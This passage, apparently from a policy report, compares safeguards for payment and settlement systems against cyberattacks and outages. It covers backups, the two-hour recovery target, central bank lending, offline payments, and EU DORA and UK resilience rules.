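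How long the bank keeps its copies also matters. If it keeps 30 nightly copies and the intruder made the first change 40 days ago, every copy contains altered records. Storage is cheap enough to keep copies for longer.

Sheltered Harbor protects customers' accounts at banks and brokers. It does not cover banks' own accounts at the central bank, which the settlement system's operator has to protect separately.

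### Two hours to reopen

International standards expect a payment, clearing or settlement system to be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* applied this to cyberattacks in June 2016. As the Association of Corporate Treasurers quotes it, operators should design and test their systems for "safe resumption" within that time. They should also be able to finish that day's settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme but plausible scenarios.

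*Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* reported that industry sources immediately objected to some of the expectations as difficult and even dangerous to meet. An operator can restart after a power cut as soon as the machines work, but after an attack it may not know which records are false. Reopening too early can then make wrong payments final, while staying closed delays payments.

The February 2025 outage supports part of this objection, although no attacker was involved. The ECB has committed to resuming T2 in its second region within two hours if the first one fails. Staff began the move shortly before 4 p.m. and settlement resumed at 6 p.m., so the move took about as long as promised. But most of the delay came before the move, while staff looked for a suspected database error that they feared copying to the second region.

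The regulators' guidance already tells operators to "exercise judgement" so that reopening does not make the risks worse. The National Law Review takes this to mean weighing the importance of settling by the end of the day against the danger of spreading the attack. On that reading, an operator must be able to reopen within two hours but does not have to do so if its records are in doubt.

Suppose, for example, that each hour of closure costs the economy €10 million, and reopening with wrong records would cost €500 million. After two hours, staff think there is a 4 per cent chance that the records are still wrong, and another hour of checks would cut this to 1 per cent. The extra hour costs €10 million but lowers the expected loss by €15 million (3 per cent of €500 million), so the system should stay shut. If the hour after that would cut the chance only from 1 to 0.5 per cent, it would lower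 the expected loss by just €2.5 million, and the system should reopen.

The answer changes late in the day. If one more hour of checks would push payments into the next day and cost €100 million, reopening with a 4 per cent risk is the better choice. Real operators don't have figures this precise, but they can agree in advance who will decide and which checks they will not skip.

Operators could use the appeal to judgement to excuse poor preparation. When CPMI and IOSCO assessed 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions as of February 2021, a small number had no recovery plans designed to meet the two-hour target, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*. CMS (2022), a law firm, adds that some did not test their defences after significant system changes. An operator that has never rehearsed a two-hour recovery may have no choice but to stay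 shut. The 2026 draft toolkit keeps the target and includes a section on the conditions for reopening safely.

### Lending, longer hours and later deadlines

Central banks can lend to banks whose incoming payments are late. A bank waiting for €100 million from a bank that cannot send payments can borrow that amount from the central bank overnight, make its own payments and repay the loan when the late payment arrives. At an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, this costs about €11,000. In Kotidis and Schreft's study, small banks that were short of incoming payments borrowed from the Federal Reserve in this way, and the disruption did not spread.

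If thieves have taken the €100 million, the bank still has to repay the loan, so borrowing only postpones the loss. Lending also cannot reconnect a bank or correct its records. A bank that is locked out of its systems may be unable to request a loan or hand over collateral, which is a good reason to leave collateral at the central bank in advance. If nobody can tell what the bank owns, the central bank cannot tell whether the bank is sound.

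Longer opening hours helped in the attack on the American supplier and in the central outages, because payments that had waited all day could still settle before midnight. Longer hours help only once the system works again. The ECB plans to extend the hours of parts of its infrastructure, but not those of the main large-value system in the short term, according to Ledger Insights' *ECB to extend TARGET hours enabling Pontes, 24/7 DLT settlement*. Permanently longer hours would also leave less time for repairs before the day's payments begin.

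If neither money nor time is available, the authorities can extend payment deadlines. The extension has to cover everyone in a chain of debts. If A owes B 100 and B owes C 90, both due today, an extra day for A alone means B still has to find 90 by tonight without A's payment.

Extending deadlines also doesn't prevent all the harm from an outage. After the February 2025 outage, more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor people in Greece received their welfare payments late. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some clients had paid interest on loans that never reached them. The next day was payday for many public employees and pensioners. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics, said that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers before the money arrived. Doing so is fairly safe after an equipment failure, because the employer's payment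 is real and will arrive, but it is riskier after an attack on records because the payment might not be real.

### A day without digital payments

On 1 December 2026 the think tank OMFIF and the company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. Over 70 per cent thought a 24-hour failure of their country's biggest payment provider would pose a critical or significant danger to financial stability. Only 8 per cent expected offline payments to be widely available in such an outage (Jones, 2026, *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*). The other 92 per cent were evenly split between expecting no offline payments and expecting limited or private ones.

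The survey's percentages fit 24 answers better than 25. If 24 central banks answered, 17 saw a critical or significant threat, and only two expected offline payments to be widely available. The survey records officials' opinions about private payment providers, so it does not measure what an outage would cost or how well central settlement systems would recover. Giesecke+Devrient has an interest in the result because it makes banknotes and sells technology for offline digital money.

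Still, the finding about offline payments has independent support. Tronco reports that in August 2024, Federal Reserve staff found no evidence of a fully offline digital payment system in regular use. Some services advertised as offline can record a purchase without a connection but need one later to complete the payment.

A shop that is offline cannot check whether a customer has already spent the same money elsewhere. If a thief copied a digital wallet holding €100 and used it in 1,000 shops before any of them reconnected, somebody would have to bear a loss of almost €100,000. Issuers can limit the amount in each wallet. People could then still buy food and medicine offline, but probably couldn't pay their rent. Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases like food and medicine.

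When ransomware hit the American payment processor BridgePay in February 2026, some shops and local governments accepted only cash. That worked because most of the country's payment systems were still running. In a national outage, cash machines and delivery networks might not cope with the surge in demand, according to the survey report. Cash and offline wallets protect households for a few days, but they cannot replace the large payments that banks make to each other, so they do not prevent a liquidity shortage among banks.

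### What EU and UK rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes several of these safeguards legal duties. Financial firms must design their networks so that parts can be cut off or isolated instantly. They must restore backups on systems separate from those that failed, and reconcile their data afterwards. They must also report major incidents and test their defences. The largest firms undergo simulated attacks at least every three years. EU authorities can oversee critical suppliers directly and named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

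DORA does not cover central banks or companies in their role as operators of payment systems. The ECB oversees the most important euro payment systems under a separate regulation, which contains its own two-hour target.

British rules put more weight on the result. Firms must identify the services whose failure would seriously harm customers or markets, and set the longest tolerable disruption for each. Since 31 March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The Treasury can also designate critical suppliers, which must then meet rules the regulators set for them. Firms can choose their methods, but the value of the rules depends on firms setting honest limits and testing them against harsh enough scenarios. An attack on many firms at once may be worse than the plausible scenarios they prepared for.

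Smaller firms have lighter duties under both systems. DORA lets some small payment and investment firms follow a simplified version, and the British resilience rules do not apply to credit unions or to many small firms. A credit union cannot pay for the same testing as a global bank, so lighter duties are sensible for each firm. But AI agents make it cheap to attack thousands of small firms, so basing protection on a firm's size suits the threat less well than it used to. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms could share the use of frontier models for defence, which would spread the cost.

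Poorer countries often have fewer specialists and less access to the best defensive models, although they use much of the same software as rich ones. Adrian and colleagues add that banks in these countries rely more on small software makers, which can be slow to repair flaws. Custom-built software may give some protection, because AI has so far been less effective against it. Central bank lending is also a weaker safeguard in these countries when the missing payments are in dollars, because their central banks can create only their own currencies.

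### The safeguards compared

The table rates evidence for a safeguard as strong if researchers measured its effect in a real incident. Evidence is moderate if people used the safeguard in a real incident but nobody measured how much it helped, and weak if it comes only from exercises, general reasoning or indirect signs.

| Safeguard | Theft | Outage | Corrupted records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
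| Divided networks | Keep intruders away from systems that send payments | Limit how much stops | Limit which records an intruder can reach | Weak for all three |
| Automatic containment | Can stop payments before staff react | Can stop an attack from spreading, but false alarms cause outages | Prevents further changes | Weak for all three |
| Disconnection | Stops further false payments | Protects other banks, but cuts off the participant's customers | Keeps new errors out of other banks' books | Moderate for theft and outages, weak for records |
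| Contingency settlement | Does not help | Settles the most urgent payments | Avoids false balances by starting from zero | Moderate for outages, weak for records |
| Protected copies | Do not recover money | Let a bank reopen on another platform | Provide a clean starting point if they are older than the error | Weak for both; an older backup did help the Bank of England in 2023 |
| Two-hour target | Does not help | Pushes operators to prepare for a fast recovery | Can do harm if an operator reopens too early | Weak for both |
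| Central bank lending | Postpones the loss | Replaces money that is late | Gives banks time to check | Moderate for outages, weak for theft and records |
| Longer hours | Do not help | Let delayed payments settle the same day | Give staff more time to check | Strong for outages, weak for records |
| Later deadlines | Do not help | Prevent penalties and defaults | Give staff more time to check | Moderate for outages, weak for records |
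| Cash and offline payments | Do not help | Let households buy essentials | Let households pay while banks check their records | Moderate for cash in local outages, weak for everything else |
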